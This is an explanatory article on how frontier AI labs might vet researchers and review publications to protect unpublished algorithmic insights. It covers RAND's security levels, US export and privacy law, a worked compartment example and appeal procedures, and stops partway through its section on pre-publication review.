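# Voluntary screening of AI researchers and publications, and why private labs resist it

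## What are sensitive AI research insights, and what is voluntary screening?

In voluntary screening, an AI company controls who may learn its unpublished research methods and what its researchers may publish about them, although no law requires it to. The companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier AI companies or labs. Their researchers know techniques that outsiders do not, and a rival company or hostile state that learned those techniques could build stronger systems sooner and for less money.

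Screening takes two forms. Personnel screening, often called vetting, checks a person before and during access to sensitive work. Publication review checks a paper, talk or post for sensitive information before release. Scientists and governments tried versions of both in nuclear physics and cryptography during the twentieth century, but using them to protect AI research insights is new.

### What counts as an insight

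*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), published by the US research organisation RAND, is the most systematic account of what the labs have to protect. It defines an algorithmic insight as a new technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves an AI system, for instance by making it more capable, more efficient or easier to deploy. It sorts insights by the stage at which developers use them.

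Training insights improve a model before or during its main training run. In 2022, for example, DeepMind researchers found that developers had been building models too large for their computing budgets, and that a smaller model trained on more text would do better on the same budget. Researchers call this the Chinchilla result, after the model that demonstrated it.

Post-training insights improve a model after its initial training run, usually at low cost. The best-known is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and further training pushes the main model towards the answers people prefer.

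Inference insights make a trained model run faster, cost less or perform better. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts the next few words and the large model checks them, which takes less time than generating them itself.

The definition covers both ideas and the code that implements them. It excludes computing hardware, raw data, finished models and textbook knowledge, unless a company has built that knowledge into something proprietary. The RAND team held a workshop with security and AI specialists in May 2025, and its coding scheme for the discussions also includes knowledge of what does not work, which the three categories do not make obvious. A lab that has spent months on a failed approach could save a rival that time by describing the failure in a sentence.

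### Why an insight is harder to lock up than a model

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. They are stored in files, and a company can keep every copy on guarded servers. In 2024, an earlier RAND team writing about the security of weights made this a rule at the second of its five security levels. Under the rule, weights stay on servers and never on laptops, which removes whole classes of attack.

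Nobody can write the same rule for an insight. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a training recipe, which exists in code, in internal documentation and in its developers' memories. A thief needs only one of these, and the developers still remember the recipe when they leave the building.

A thief also benefits differently from each. Someone who steals weights can run the model immediately without doing their own research, while someone who steals an insight gets no working model but can apply the insight to every model they train afterwards. If a competitor had obtained RLHF before its inventors described it publicly, the competitor would have gained no product that day, but would have had an advantage in each later generation of models. Someone who has the weights can also work out some of the methods behind them, so RAND treats protecting insights as an addition to protecting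 weights.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list six properties on which insights differ. Size, access, medium and observability affect how hard an insight is to protect, while transferability and shelf life affect how much an adversary would want it. Nearly all of these properties favor the adversary in the case of the transformer, the network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that most large language models still use.

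A sensitive AI research insight is very short. For example, one sentence can explain most of the idea behind the transformer. Earlier language networks read a passage word by word and carried a running summary forward, while a transformer compares every word with every other at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel. A full training pipeline, by contrast, may run to tens of thousands of lines of code, which nobody could memorise.

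Everyone who trains, adapts or serves a model needs to know its design, whereas a small team can keep some training tricks to itself. The design is held in papers, code, slides, people's memories and even the model's weights. Outsiders can infer part of it from the model's outputs, response times and benchmark results. Some insights are even easier to observe. Once a company sells a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers, every competitor knows that such a model is possible. But a subtle change to training may leave no outward sign.

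The transformer also transfers easily. Its inventors built it for translation, and others soon used it for images and speech. An insight's shelf life depends on how long it stays useful and how long it takes somebody else to find it. The transformer has stayed useful for nine years so far. Nobody can know how long others would have taken to find it, because Google published it.

RAND concludes that a valuable insight is not necessarily easy to protect. Workshop participants said that an idea like the transformer could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. This is plausible, but only one of the twenty participants had expertise in AI research and most came from security, so they were better placed to judge how ideas leak than how much they are worth. The example also relies on hindsight, since an eavesdropper in 2017 would have heard many short ideas, most of them worth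 little. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many changes look good in small experiments but disappoint in large ones. The expensive part of a secret is often finding out that the idea works at scale. That knowledge is also hard to protect, because it takes fewer words to pass on than the idea itself.

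### How much the insights are worth

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues measure the stakes by how fast better methods reduce the need for computing power, or compute. From 2012 to 2023, the compute that a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, a roughly threefold efficiency gain each year. Meanwhile, developers were increasing the compute behind the largest models about fivefold a year. These gains multiply, so effective compute (hardware adjusted for better methods) grew more than tenfold a year.

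The eight-month figure comes from a 2024 paper in which Ho and several co-authors analysed 231 language models. Their central estimate was 8.4 months, with a wide 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

Newer estimates vary more widely, partly because researchers hold different things constant. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach) holds data and model size constant. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) tracks the falling price of running models, excluding the part due to cheaper hardware and competition. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) averages four published rates, giving half the weight to one based on running costs. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares the compute used to train models of equal estimated capability. Ho's personal best guess tries to include post-training as well. The highest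 figure comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the cheapest model yet to reach each level of capability.

| Source | Yearly gain in efficiency | Equivalent halving time |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6× | 18 months |
| Tadepalli | 2.5× | 9 months |
| *The Price of Progress* | about 3× | 7½ months |
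| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× | 4½ months |
| Epoch AI (Ho's best guess) | 10× | 3½ months |
| MIRI | 60× | 2 months |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6 times a year. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and can see unpublished work that academics cannot, gave a guess of about 4 times in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Ho's own guess has an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times, and he admits that it might change from one day to the next. The evidence doesn't support an estimate much more precise than "several times a year".

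The source of the gain matters more for screening than the exact rate. Ho suspects that much of it comes from better training data rather than better algorithms. Developers now filter their data heavily, generate some of it artificially, and use distillation, in which a small model is trained on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities for 3% of the compute. If Ho is right, a lab's methods for preparing data are among its most valuable knowledge. RAND counts these methods as insights, but not the datasets themselves. Some of the highest estimates of progress may also reflect how easily a follower can learn from a leader's models, although several studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found very rapid progress.

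Another explanation is that a few ideas produced most of the progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) compares old and new designs by experiment. It estimates that two changes could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023: the move to the transformer from the LSTM, an older design that reads in sequence, and the Chinchilla result. Both produce larger gains at larger scale. In Ho's account of the experiments, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM was 6.3-fold at 10<sup>15</sup> operations of training compute and 26-fold at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. Extrapolating to 10<sup>23</sup>, near the frontier of 2024, gives a total gain of more than 20,000-fold. Ho calls this extrapolation across five orders of magnitude heroic, so the exact figure deserves little trust, though the claim that the gains grow with scale is more credible.

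Both of those ideas were also public. The historical rate largely reflects a period when labs published their best work, and nobody outside the labs can say how valuable the methods they now withhold are. The rate does show that one short idea can be very valuable to someone with the hardware to use it.

### Who could use a stolen insight

RAND's main caveat is that a stolen training recipe helps only those with enough compute, data and engineering talent to follow it. A thief without these might still sell the recipe to someone better equipped, or use it to fill a particular gap.

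Work on scale strengthens the caveat. Forecasters conventionally write capability as *C* = *A* × *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute, so a stolen improvement in *A* multiplies capability by the same factor whether the thief has a small compute budget or a large one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) rejects this formula because past progress has helped large training runs more than small ones. It describes an extreme alternative in which better algorithms raise capability only while *T* exceeds *A*. Once *A* reaches *T*, a group gains nothing from better algorithms until it buys more chips. The truth is presumably somewhere between the two. The closer it is to the alternative, the more the danger from a leak is limited to a few rich companies and states.

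DeepSeek, a Chinese company, benefited from both new methods and a lot of hardware. Its V3 and R1 models competed with leading American ones on several benchmarks with about a tenth of the compute, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues credit new methods for at least part of that. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million, but that covered only the final training run. Outside analysts put its total spending on servers at around $1.6 billion.

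Writing for RAND, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which insights companies should share and which they should secure. They observe that the answer depends on whether an insight could enable harm, how soon others would find it anyway, and what one thinks about the pace of AI development as a whole. A technique that improves medical reasoning raises different concerns from one that makes weapons easier to build, and many insights make every model better at everything. There is no agreed list of sensitive insights, so in practice "sensitive" means whatever a company, or a government with influence over it, has decided to protect.

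### Voluntary for whom?

Both kinds of screening depend on that decision. Personnel screening addresses the insider threat, the risk that someone with legitimate access takes information or passes it on. It works alongside compartments, which are sets of information that only named people may access. Publication review deals mostly with honest disclosure by researchers who want credit for their work and may not see what a competitor could learn from it. RAND defines five insight security levels (ISLs), each meant to withstand a stronger attacker than the last. Screening of new hires starts at level 3 and publication review at level 4.

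A scheme is usually called voluntary if no law obliges the company to adopt it, but it may still be a condition of employment for the people who work there. An applicant who dislikes a background check can turn down the offer, whereas an existing employee faced with new travel limits and a duty to report personal relationships (both appear at RAND's level 4) must consent or resign. That choice is less free if the employee's visa depends on the job. A sought-after researcher with other offers is in a much stronger position to refuse than a junior engineer.

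Companies also vary in how free they are to stop screening. A lab that screens its staff because its security chief recommends it can stop next month. A lab that screens because a government asked may also be formally free to stop, but that government may be its customer, its future regulator, and its only source of certain kinds of help. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that companies will be unable to implement some measures at the top two levels without government assistance. They frame their work around a company that "wishes to—or is expected to" protect an insight, and being expected to do so can involve considerable pressure.

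In practice, arrangements vary in formality. In the least formal, a team shares sensitive results only with colleagues who need them, and nobody signs anything. RAND's level 2 requires little more than this. In a more formal arrangement, the company puts the policy in writing and has staff sign a nondisclosure agreement for each compartment. The company can still abandon the policy, but a court may enforce the agreement against an employee who breaks it, so a scheme that is optional for the company can legally bind its employees.

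Measures that a company accepts at a government's request come next, followed by the conditions attached to a government contract. For example, a firm that wants classified work needs staff with security clearances, which are government permissions to see classified information. The firm can avoid this requirement only by refusing the work.

At the mandatory end of the range, the law applies whether or not the company agrees. In a separate study of how to secure frontier AI, RAND researchers drew lessons from seven US security regimes in industries that include nuclear power, chemicals and health care. US export rules can already apply directly to research know-how. They treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". A foreign person is, broadly, anyone who is not a citizen, a lawful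 permanent resident or a protected refugee or asylee. Where the rules require a licence, an employer must obtain one before sharing the technology, even with a colleague in the same office.

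## How is a researcher screened, and what does the law permit?

A company that screens its researchers designs most of the procedure itself. It decides which information would do the most harm if leaked, which jobs give access to that information, what to ask the people who hold those jobs, and how to act on their answers. Employment and export law limit what the company may do at several of these steps.

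Two recent proposals describe such a procedure for AI labs. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Khawam and Schnabel, Just Security, 2026) adapts the methods that defence contractors and chip makers already use for foreign staff. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter scheme, written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from the labs and is named after the highest of RAND's five security levels for model weights. Both can be read alongside the personnel measures in RAND's levels for insights.

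### Ranking the information and the jobs

A company classifies its information before it screens people. At RAND's level 3, it gives each research document a label, such as "internal", "restricted" or "highly restricted", based on the competitive damage and security risk that disclosure would cause. The label determines where the company stores the document and who can approve access to it.

Thiergart and colleagues would then have the company assign every position one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for the custodians of model weights. The company would review each position's level once a year and whenever its duties changed. This follows the US government practice of grading a position by the damage its holder could do through misconduct. Because the grade depends on the job, people who do the same work should face the same depth of checking,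 whatever their nationality.

Khawam and Schnabel propose three tiers of screening. For most employees, the company would check only whether US export law counts them as foreign persons and whether they appear on government lists of restricted parties. It would also review the foreign contacts of employees who query unreleased models, or who test whether models can help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The few employees who could move raw model weights or disable a model's safeguards would answer a detailed questionnaire. The company would judge them by criteria like those for a security clearance and keep checking them afterwards.

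Both schemes grade jobs mainly by access to models, which suits protecting weights better than protecting insights. A researcher may know a complete training recipe but never handle raw weights. Khawam and Schnabel's criteria would put her in the middle tier at most, below an engineer who can copy the weights without understanding them. Thiergart and colleagues list AI research among the assets that need protection, but their grades also depend on access to the most capable models and to security-critical infrastructure. A company that worried mainly about insights would have to put the researcher in a higher tier.

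RAND's levels grade attackers rather than jobs, and each level includes everything below it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add these measures for people and for compartments at each level:

| Level | Attacker | Added measures for staff | Separation of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs | Nondisclosure agreements that cover insights | None |
| ISL2 | Professional opportunists | Security training, whistleblower protection, a formal exit procedure | Informal sharing by need |
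| ISL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Screening of new hires, spot checks, software that flags unusual behaviour | Named compartments with access lists |
| ISL4 | Most operations by leading state agencies | Reporting of relationships, approval of travel, compulsory holidays, searches on leaving secure areas | Separate encryption keys for each compartment |
| ISL5 | Top-priority state operations | Government-cleared staff or an equivalent, no remote work, possibly housing on site | Separate buildings and separate staff |

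Most of the stricter measures apply only to people with access to sensitive insights, so a company at level 4 would still have to grade its jobs before it knew whose travel to restrict.

### Status and list checks

The lightest check establishes whether an employee is a foreign person and, if so, which country's rules apply. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian technology and technology with both civilian and military uses. According to its *Deemed Export FAQs*, which date from before 2013, BIS generally goes by a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence. An Indian citizen who has become a permanent resident of the United Kingdom counts as British, even while working in the United States. If someone's status remains unclear, BIS looks at their family, professional,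 financial and employment ties.

List checks compare an employee and their affiliations with government lists such as the Entity List, which names organisations that are subject to special export restrictions. The checks have to establish whether a tie is current, because that can change which technology needs a licence. In one example from the FAQs, a company hires an Indian citizen who used to work for a listed Indian organisation, and it needs a licence only for technology that would require one for India anyway. In another, the Indian citizen is still employed by the listed organisation but on sabbatical. Sharing technology with that person counts as sharing it with the organisation, so the company needs a licence even for technology that it could otherwise send to India without one.

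Companies can also break the law by asking too much. The Immigration and Nationality Act generally forbids employers to base hiring, firing, recruitment or other treatment of workers on citizenship, immigration status or national origin. The U.S. Department of Justice's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024) warns that department investigations have found employers who violated the Act because they misunderstood export law. The law firm Covington (2024) notes that these investigations have continued.

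General Motors made such a mistake. Its settlement with the department, as National Law Review describes it, requires the company to stop demanding foreign passports from lawful permanent residents as a condition of employment. Permanent residents are not foreign persons, so export rules gave the company no reason to check their foreign passports. The settlement also requires General Motors to separate its check on permission to work from its export assessment. An AI lab could do the same by verifying everyone's permission to work in the ordinary way, then asking about export status only for jobs that involve controlled technology.

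BIS states that its rules do not regulate employment. A company may hire anyone who has permission to work, and needs a licence only to release certain technology to them. According to a law-firm commentary on JD Supra, the Justice Department expects employers to allow a reasonable time to obtain the licence. A lab that turned down foreign applicants to avoid the paperwork would be taking a legal risk.

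### Questions about foreign contacts

Khawam and Schnabel take their middle-tier review from the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the State Department applies to defence technology. Section 126.18 (eCFR, *Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers to employees*) covers foreign companies that already have permission to hold unclassified American defence items. Such a company may share the items with employees from third countries if those employees hold a clearance from the host government, or if the company has them sign nondisclosure agreements and screens them for "substantive contacts" with restricted countries.

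Khawam and Schnabel offer the section as a model of what to ask, though it does not authorise an American lab to share anything with its own foreign staff. Substantive contacts include regular travel to a restricted country, a home or business relationships there, a salary from it, recent or continuing contact with its agents, brokers or nationals, and continued allegiance to it. They also include any other conduct that suggests a risk of diversion, meaning that the technology might reach someone who has no right to it. The company must keep its screening records for five years.

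The State Department wrote the section partly to reduce intrusive questioning. Akin Gump's *New ITAR Exemption for Dual and Third Country National Employees* (2011) explains that earlier requirements had effectively forced foreign firms to collect their employees' nationalities and countries of birth, which conflicted with privacy, labour and human-rights law abroad. Under the section, therefore, nationality alone does not bar access.

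For some employees, though, this test may differ little from a nationality test. The rule in the eCFR presumes a risk of diversion if an employee has substantive contacts with people from the most tightly restricted countries, including China, unless the State Department decides otherwise. The test covers continuing contact with a country's nationals, which could include phone calls to parents. It does improve on a passport check, since it flags an American with business partners in a restricted country and can clear a researcher who left that country long ago and kept no ties. But a lab that copied the wording without deciding which contacts matter would flag nearly every recent Chinese immigrant on its staff.

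### The deepest checks, and consent

Applicants for US national security posts fill in a long form called the SF-86. Thiergart and colleagues propose a "Private SF-86", a similar disclosure packet that the company checks against the private sources it may lawfully use. They would have everyone complete it, including staff at SenL-1. At the top two levels, they would add interviews with the employee and with referees. Khawam and Schnabel would reserve the detailed questionnaire for their top tier.

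The two proposals address different dangers. Thiergart and colleagues want to withstand an operation comparable to a thousand experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Such an attacker would have the time and money to start with a junior employee and work inwards. Khawam and Schnabel want to manage export risk without driving away foreign researchers. The full packet for every member of staff looks excessive for a lab that faces ordinary commercial rivals.

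Many labs have their headquarters in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) requires a person's consent when an employer uses an investigative report from a third party. As Khawam and Schnabel summarise it, the employer must tell the person in writing about the nature and scope of the inquiry, obtain their written authorisation, and let them request a copy of the report.

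The right to a copy creates a problem for counterintelligence. If an investigator finds that an applicant has an undisclosed link to a foreign intelligence service, showing the applicant the report warns them and may reveal how the investigator found out. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organisation that works against economic espionage, told the US Senate Judiciary Committee that ICRAA's requirements can stop companies from running foreign-influence checks at all. But most people who ask for their report are not spies, and the copy is their best chance to discover that an investigator has confused them with somebody else.

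### Judging the answers

Before a company sees a researcher's answers, it should write down the criteria it will use to judge them. Otherwise one manager may overlook a debt or a foreign relative that another treats as disqualifying, and the company will struggle to explain the difference if a rejected employee complains of discrimination.

For the most sensitive roles, Khawam and Schnabel would adapt SEAD-4, the guidelines the US government uses to decide who may hold a security clearance. The factors they mention include foreign influence, meaning people or interests abroad through which somebody could put pressure on the employee; foreign preference, meaning signs that the employee favours another country over the United States; and financial vulnerability, since someone in serious debt is easier to bribe. Decision-makers weigh such factors together, so having a relative abroad does not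 necessarily disqualify someone.

A lab that borrowed these criteria still could not search the government's intelligence files, and a private questionnaire reveals little about someone who lies carefully. Thiergart and colleagues call their scheme the strongest feasible private approximation of a government clearance, but they also call private vetting inherently limited. Labs may eventually need help through classified contracts, information-sharing arrangements or new legislation. SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, which appears to be a later version of the same rule, offers two routes for the most sensitive staff. Either the government investigates and decides, or the company runs the tiers itself, in which case its checks would work much better if the government shared information.

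### Granting or limiting access

A company can admit someone to part of a project, or admit them under supervision, rather than simply accept or reject them. In the SL5 scheme, only SenL-5 staff may enter the most sensitive areas unescorted, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times. Someone at SenL-4 can enter with an escort, who logs everything they do. Staff whose checks are unfinished can have provisional access if the company adds other safeguards.

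Export law may limit access even for someone who passes every check. A deemed export needs a licence only if sending the technology to the employee's country would need one and no exception applies. The rules depend on the kind of technology, not its commercial value, so a valuable training trick might need no licence. In that case, only the company's own policy keeps it from anyone on the staff. The rules also exclude published technology and fundamental research, which BIS defines as research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. Work that a lab keeps as a trade secret does not meet that definition.

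AI complicates export control because a model can generate controlled information that nobody at the company has stored. Khawam and Schnabel give the example of a pre-launch test of whether a model can help with weapons or cyberattacks. If the model answers well, the test may release controlled technology to the person running it. The lab cannot always know beforehand whether an answer will fall under the EAR, ITAR or neither.

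An employer applying for a deemed-export licence must provide the employee's passport, visa and work authorisation, a résumé, a letter of explanation and a technology control plan, according to BIS's current guidelines, which the law firm Locke Lord (2024) dates to September 2024. BIS's stated policy is to approve an application if the rules allow the technology to go to the employee's home country, the risk of diversion is acceptable, and the employer agrees to the conditions. The employee must stay away from the controlled work until the licence arrives. An employer sponsoring someone for an H-1B visa, the usual visa for skilled workers, must also tell the immigration service if the job requires an export licence, according to Mondaq.

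Nationality matters most here. The EAR contain exceptions that let nationals of partner countries receive some controlled technology without a licence, but Khawam and Schnabel report that no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. Under ITAR, the State Department's policy is to deny licences for Chinese nationals. Khawam and Schnabel conclude that a lab may have to exclude some employees from work designed to draw weapons-related answers out of a model, but can usually let them use it for other work.

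A technology control plan collects these decisions in one document. BIS looks for six elements: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training, and self-evaluation. Other industries log who opened which file, but Khawam and Schnabel would have AI labs log what employees type into internal models and what the models produce. The logs deter misuse and give the company evidence if it needs to report a violation. They also record in detail how its researchers think and work, so the company would have to protect them as carefully as the research.

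RAND's level 5 goes much further than a control plan. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would restrict certain insights to staff cleared by a single country, such as cleared US persons, who would not routinely share them with foreign-national colleagues. A lab that adopted this rule voluntarily would be treating workers differently because of their citizenship or status, which the INA generally forbids. The rule would presumably be easier to defend legally if a government contract required the clearances. Labs may therefore find it difficult to adopt the strictest form of voluntary screening lawfully without government involvement.

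### Compartments, and the case of Dr. Chen

Screening will miss some people, so a company also limits how much any one person can learn. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this by following one request through every security level at an imaginary company. The company's training team has found a recipe that reaches a given level of capability with much less compute than competitors need. Dr. Chen, who works on the team that selects training data, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the data.

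With no protection, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Dr. Chen downloads it to her laptop. An attacker who takes over any of their accounts gets the whole recipe. At level 1, the company encrypts and logs its messages, but any employee can still open the training team's files.

At level 2, Dr. Chen asks her manager, who asks the head of the training team. He sends a summary of how efficiency varies with the data, but not the recipe. This takes almost no effort, but it depends entirely on managers remembering to do it.

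At level 3, the teams become formal compartments with codewords, ALPINE for training and SUMMIT for data. An ALPINE researcher writes a summary that leaves out the techniques and sends it to SUMMIT through a logged channel. The monitoring system raises an alert because nothing has passed between the two before. One such transfer is innocent, but an employee who requested material from one compartment after another would stand out in the logs.

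At level 4, two people in ALPINE must approve the request. Each compartment has its own encryption keys, so an intruder who controls every SUMMIT server still cannot read ALPINE's files. Dr. Chen's copy of the summary carries a unique mark that would identify it if it leaked, and the operating system tags any document she writes from it.

At level 5, Dr. Chen doesn't know who works in ALPINE. Her request goes through administrators who aren't cleared to see technical content. Two ALPINE researchers prepare the summary in a shielded building, and a security officer reviews it. Staff then carry it on removable media to a handover point under a two-person rule.

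A spy who passed every background check and joined SUMMIT would learn a lot about data but almost nothing about the recipe. Because planted employees are so hard to detect, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues regard compartments as the main defence against them. But compartments work unusually well in this example because Dr. Chen has a narrow question that a summary can answer. Researchers often make progress by combining ideas from several areas before they know what to ask, and the RAND team accepts that banning work across compartments would hinder AI research in particular. Compartments also need protection from the company's own AI tools, since a coding assistant that can read the whole codebase may show ALPINE's methods to someone in SUMMIT who isn't allowed to see them.

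### Three employees

Consider how a lab in California might apply Khawam and Schnabel's tiers to three people.

A Canadian engineer on a work visa maintains a lab's billing system. The lab checks her export status and checks her name against the government's lists. She is a foreign person, but her work is unlikely to involve controlled technology, so the lab has no reason to ask about her family, travel or debts. Under the SL5 scheme, she would complete the full disclosure packet, sign a nondisclosure agreement and acknowledge that the company monitors her work.

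A Chinese citizen, also on a work visa, tests whether unreleased models can help someone make biological weapons. He goes through the same two checks, and the lab then asks about his travel to China and any home, income or business relationships there. It also asks whom he deals with in China and in what capacity, and a sensible policy would treat contact with his parents differently from contact with a government talent recruiter. Even if his answers are satisfactory, the lab must consider what information the tests could release to him. It may need a licence to share some of the outputs with him, and if others could count as defence data, it will probably move him to different tests. It should base that decision on the controlled material and avoid any general rule about Chinese staff.

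An American citizen administers the servers that store the model weights. Giving her access raises no deemed-export question because she is not a foreign person, but she faces the most thorough check of the three. The lab asks about her debts, her foreign ties and anything else that could expose her to pressure, and it keeps checking after she starts. If it buys an investigative report on her, ICRAA entitles her to notice and a copy. The SL5 scheme would add interviews with her referees, a second person's approval for critical operations, and restrictions that continue after she leaves.

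Export law requires the lab to do a great deal about the Chinese tester but nothing about the American administrator, who could cause more damage. Only the lab's own screening addresses the risk she poses.

### When the company refuses

An employee who loses access may lose the most interesting part of the job, or the job itself. A fair appeal would give the employee the reason for the decision, a chance to answer it, and a hearing before someone other than the original decision-maker. Neither RAND's personnel measures nor Khawam and Schnabel's article provides for such an appeal. The closest thing in the rules they draw on is the State Department's power to set aside the presumption of risk under section 126.18, but the employee has no right to have that power used.

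Khawam and Schnabel propose two ways around the conflict with ICRAA, and both would make an appeal harder. Under one, the government would keep the counterintelligence findings and send the lab only a recommendation about access. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 already lists help with personnel vetting as a form of assistance that agencies may offer AI companies. A lab that received only a recommendation would have no sensitive report to disclose, but the employee would have nothing to inspect, and the manager who refused access might not know the reason either. If the government's file confused two people with similar names, neither the lab nor the employee could tell.

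The other remedy is for Congress to override ICRAA and similar state laws for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs. The article calls this narrow preemption because it would remove only the procedural requirements that obstruct security checks and leave the other protections in place. Employees rely on those requirements to find out what an investigator has written about them, so how much they would lose depends on how tightly Congress defines the jobs. A definition limited to people who can move weights would affect a handful at each company, while one covering everyone who uses an unreleased model could include most of the research staff.

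A lab could reduce the harm under either arrangement without revealing its sources. It could tell the employee the general concern, such as an undeclared business interest abroad, and accept documents in reply. A senior person outside the employee's management chain could then review the case. If the concern remained, the lab could offer work in a less sensitive compartment before considering dismissal. Some of these steps would warn a real spy, and the lab has to weigh that risk against the number of innocent people who would otherwise lose their positions without explanation.

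### Checking again, and closing access

Because circumstances change after hiring, Thiergart and colleagues would repeat the screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5. They would also repeat it when an employee moves to a more sensitive job or when monitoring turns up something worrying. The two intervals differ by only five months, so the levels differ mainly in the depth of the check and the obligations on the employee. SenL-3 staff must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs, and SenL-4 staff must also notify the company of their travel.

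Monitoring continues between checks. At RAND's level 3, software flags departures from each employee's normal use of the company's systems, such as a sudden rise in downloads. At level 4, a security team combines records of building entry, travel, unusual meetings and communications, including the content of messages. Staff with access to the most sensitive insights must disclose any relationship that could create a conflict of interest or expose them to coercion. Compulsory holidays can also reveal something an employee is hiding, because a colleague does their job while they are away.

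Thiergart and colleagues build on a security catalogue from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which points to evidence that workplace disputes and lasting resentment often precede some kinds of insider crime. The catalogue recommends that investigators use personnel records, but warns that this raises serious privacy concerns. Using these records could also discourage honest complaints, because to a monitoring team, an employee who objects to a safety decision may look much like one with a grievance. RAND's level 2 includes protected channels for reporting security concerns, and a company that adds monitoring at level 3 will depend on employees trusting those channels.

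The last step is a formal exit procedure, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put at level 2, one level below the screening of new hires. The company cancels the departing employee's access to buildings and systems, takes back its devices, confirms that they have returned or deleted any data in personal accounts, and reminds them of the agreements they signed. The SL5 scheme adds restrictions after employment for SenL-5 staff, but these cover the custodians of weights and might not apply to a researcher who leaves knowing the training recipe.

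### What the labs disclose

Frontier AI companies publish little about how they screen their staff, so outsiders cannot be sure which of these measures they use. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think many developers may already have the measures at levels 1 and 2. That would mean exit procedures and some need-to-know sharing of information, but not necessarily background screening of new researchers.

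There is some evidence that the labs are considering more screening. The SL5 standard lists OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, Jason Clinton, among its contributors. But it thanks them as individuals and says that contributors do not necessarily endorse everything in the document, so their names do not show that either company follows it.

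In June 2026, after the Commerce Department restricted foreign persons' access to two of Anthropic's models, the company cut off its own foreign-person employees as well as its customers, Just Security reports. Anthropic must therefore have had some way to tell which of its employees were foreign persons. Identifying foreign persons is the lightest check in any of these schemes, and it does not show whether the company also reviews contacts, finances or travel.

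## How is a paper reviewed before publication?

Personnel screening limits who learns an insight, but the people who pass it still write papers, give talks and post online, so publication review checks what they intend to disclose. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list conference presentations among the ways employees accidentally reveal sensitive information, and they warn that technical controls alone cannot deal with this. In their scheme, publication review begins at ISL4, the level at which the attacker is a state agency.

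Companies that worry only about commercial rivals also review papers, and Google was checking its scientists' work for trade secrets by 2020. Outsiders know about such reviews mainly because employees have described them to journalists, so a general description has to combine those reports with proposals for how review could work.

### From draft to decision

Suppose a team at a lab finds a way to filter training data that cuts the compute needed for a given capability by a third. The team's draft paper explains the filter, gives the settings that worked at full scale and lists several approaches that failed. It compares the lab's current model with a rival's, which does better on two tests. It also mentions that a small change to the filter would leave the model with more information about dangerous pathogens.

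The lab first needs a rule for which drafts to review. It could choose drafts by topic, as Google did in 2020 with a list of subjects that required extra consultation, or by their link to a current product, which seems to matter most at Google DeepMind today. A lab that compartmentalizes its research could also choose by the author's access, so that anyone admitted to a restricted project submits every paper, slide deck and blog post. A topic list is easy to apply but misses any insight that nobody thought to list. A rule based on access would catch more, but it would also send reviewers many harmless drafts.

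The number of papers under review matters because researchers may avoid a process that wastes their time. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit of technology companies, academics and civil-society groups, recommends identifying low-risk work quickly so that reviewers can concentrate on the rest. The data-filtering paper would not count as low-risk under any of the three rules.

The company then has to decide who reviews the draft. The authors understand the method best, but they want to publish, and few researchers have training in risk assessment. A lawyer or press officer is less invested in publishing but may not notice that one line in an appendix reveals the method. This draft needs one reviewer who knows how rivals filter their data and another who knows what someone planning a biological attack would lack. The Partnership suggests a shared pool of outside experts, bound by nondisclosure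 agreements, whom companies could consult on hard cases.

Reviewers then must establish four things: whether a reader could reproduce the method, whether a rival would gain from it, whether it could enable serious harm, and whether others would soon find it anyway. In this draft, the settings and failed approaches probably reveal more than the basic idea, because they would spare a competitor expensive experiments. The pathogen remark would help a competitor little but could help an attacker. If several university groups are already close to the same filter, withholding the paper would protect very little, and its authors would lose the credit. But reviewers can't see what other companies have found and kept secret, so they often have to guess whether others would soon find the method.

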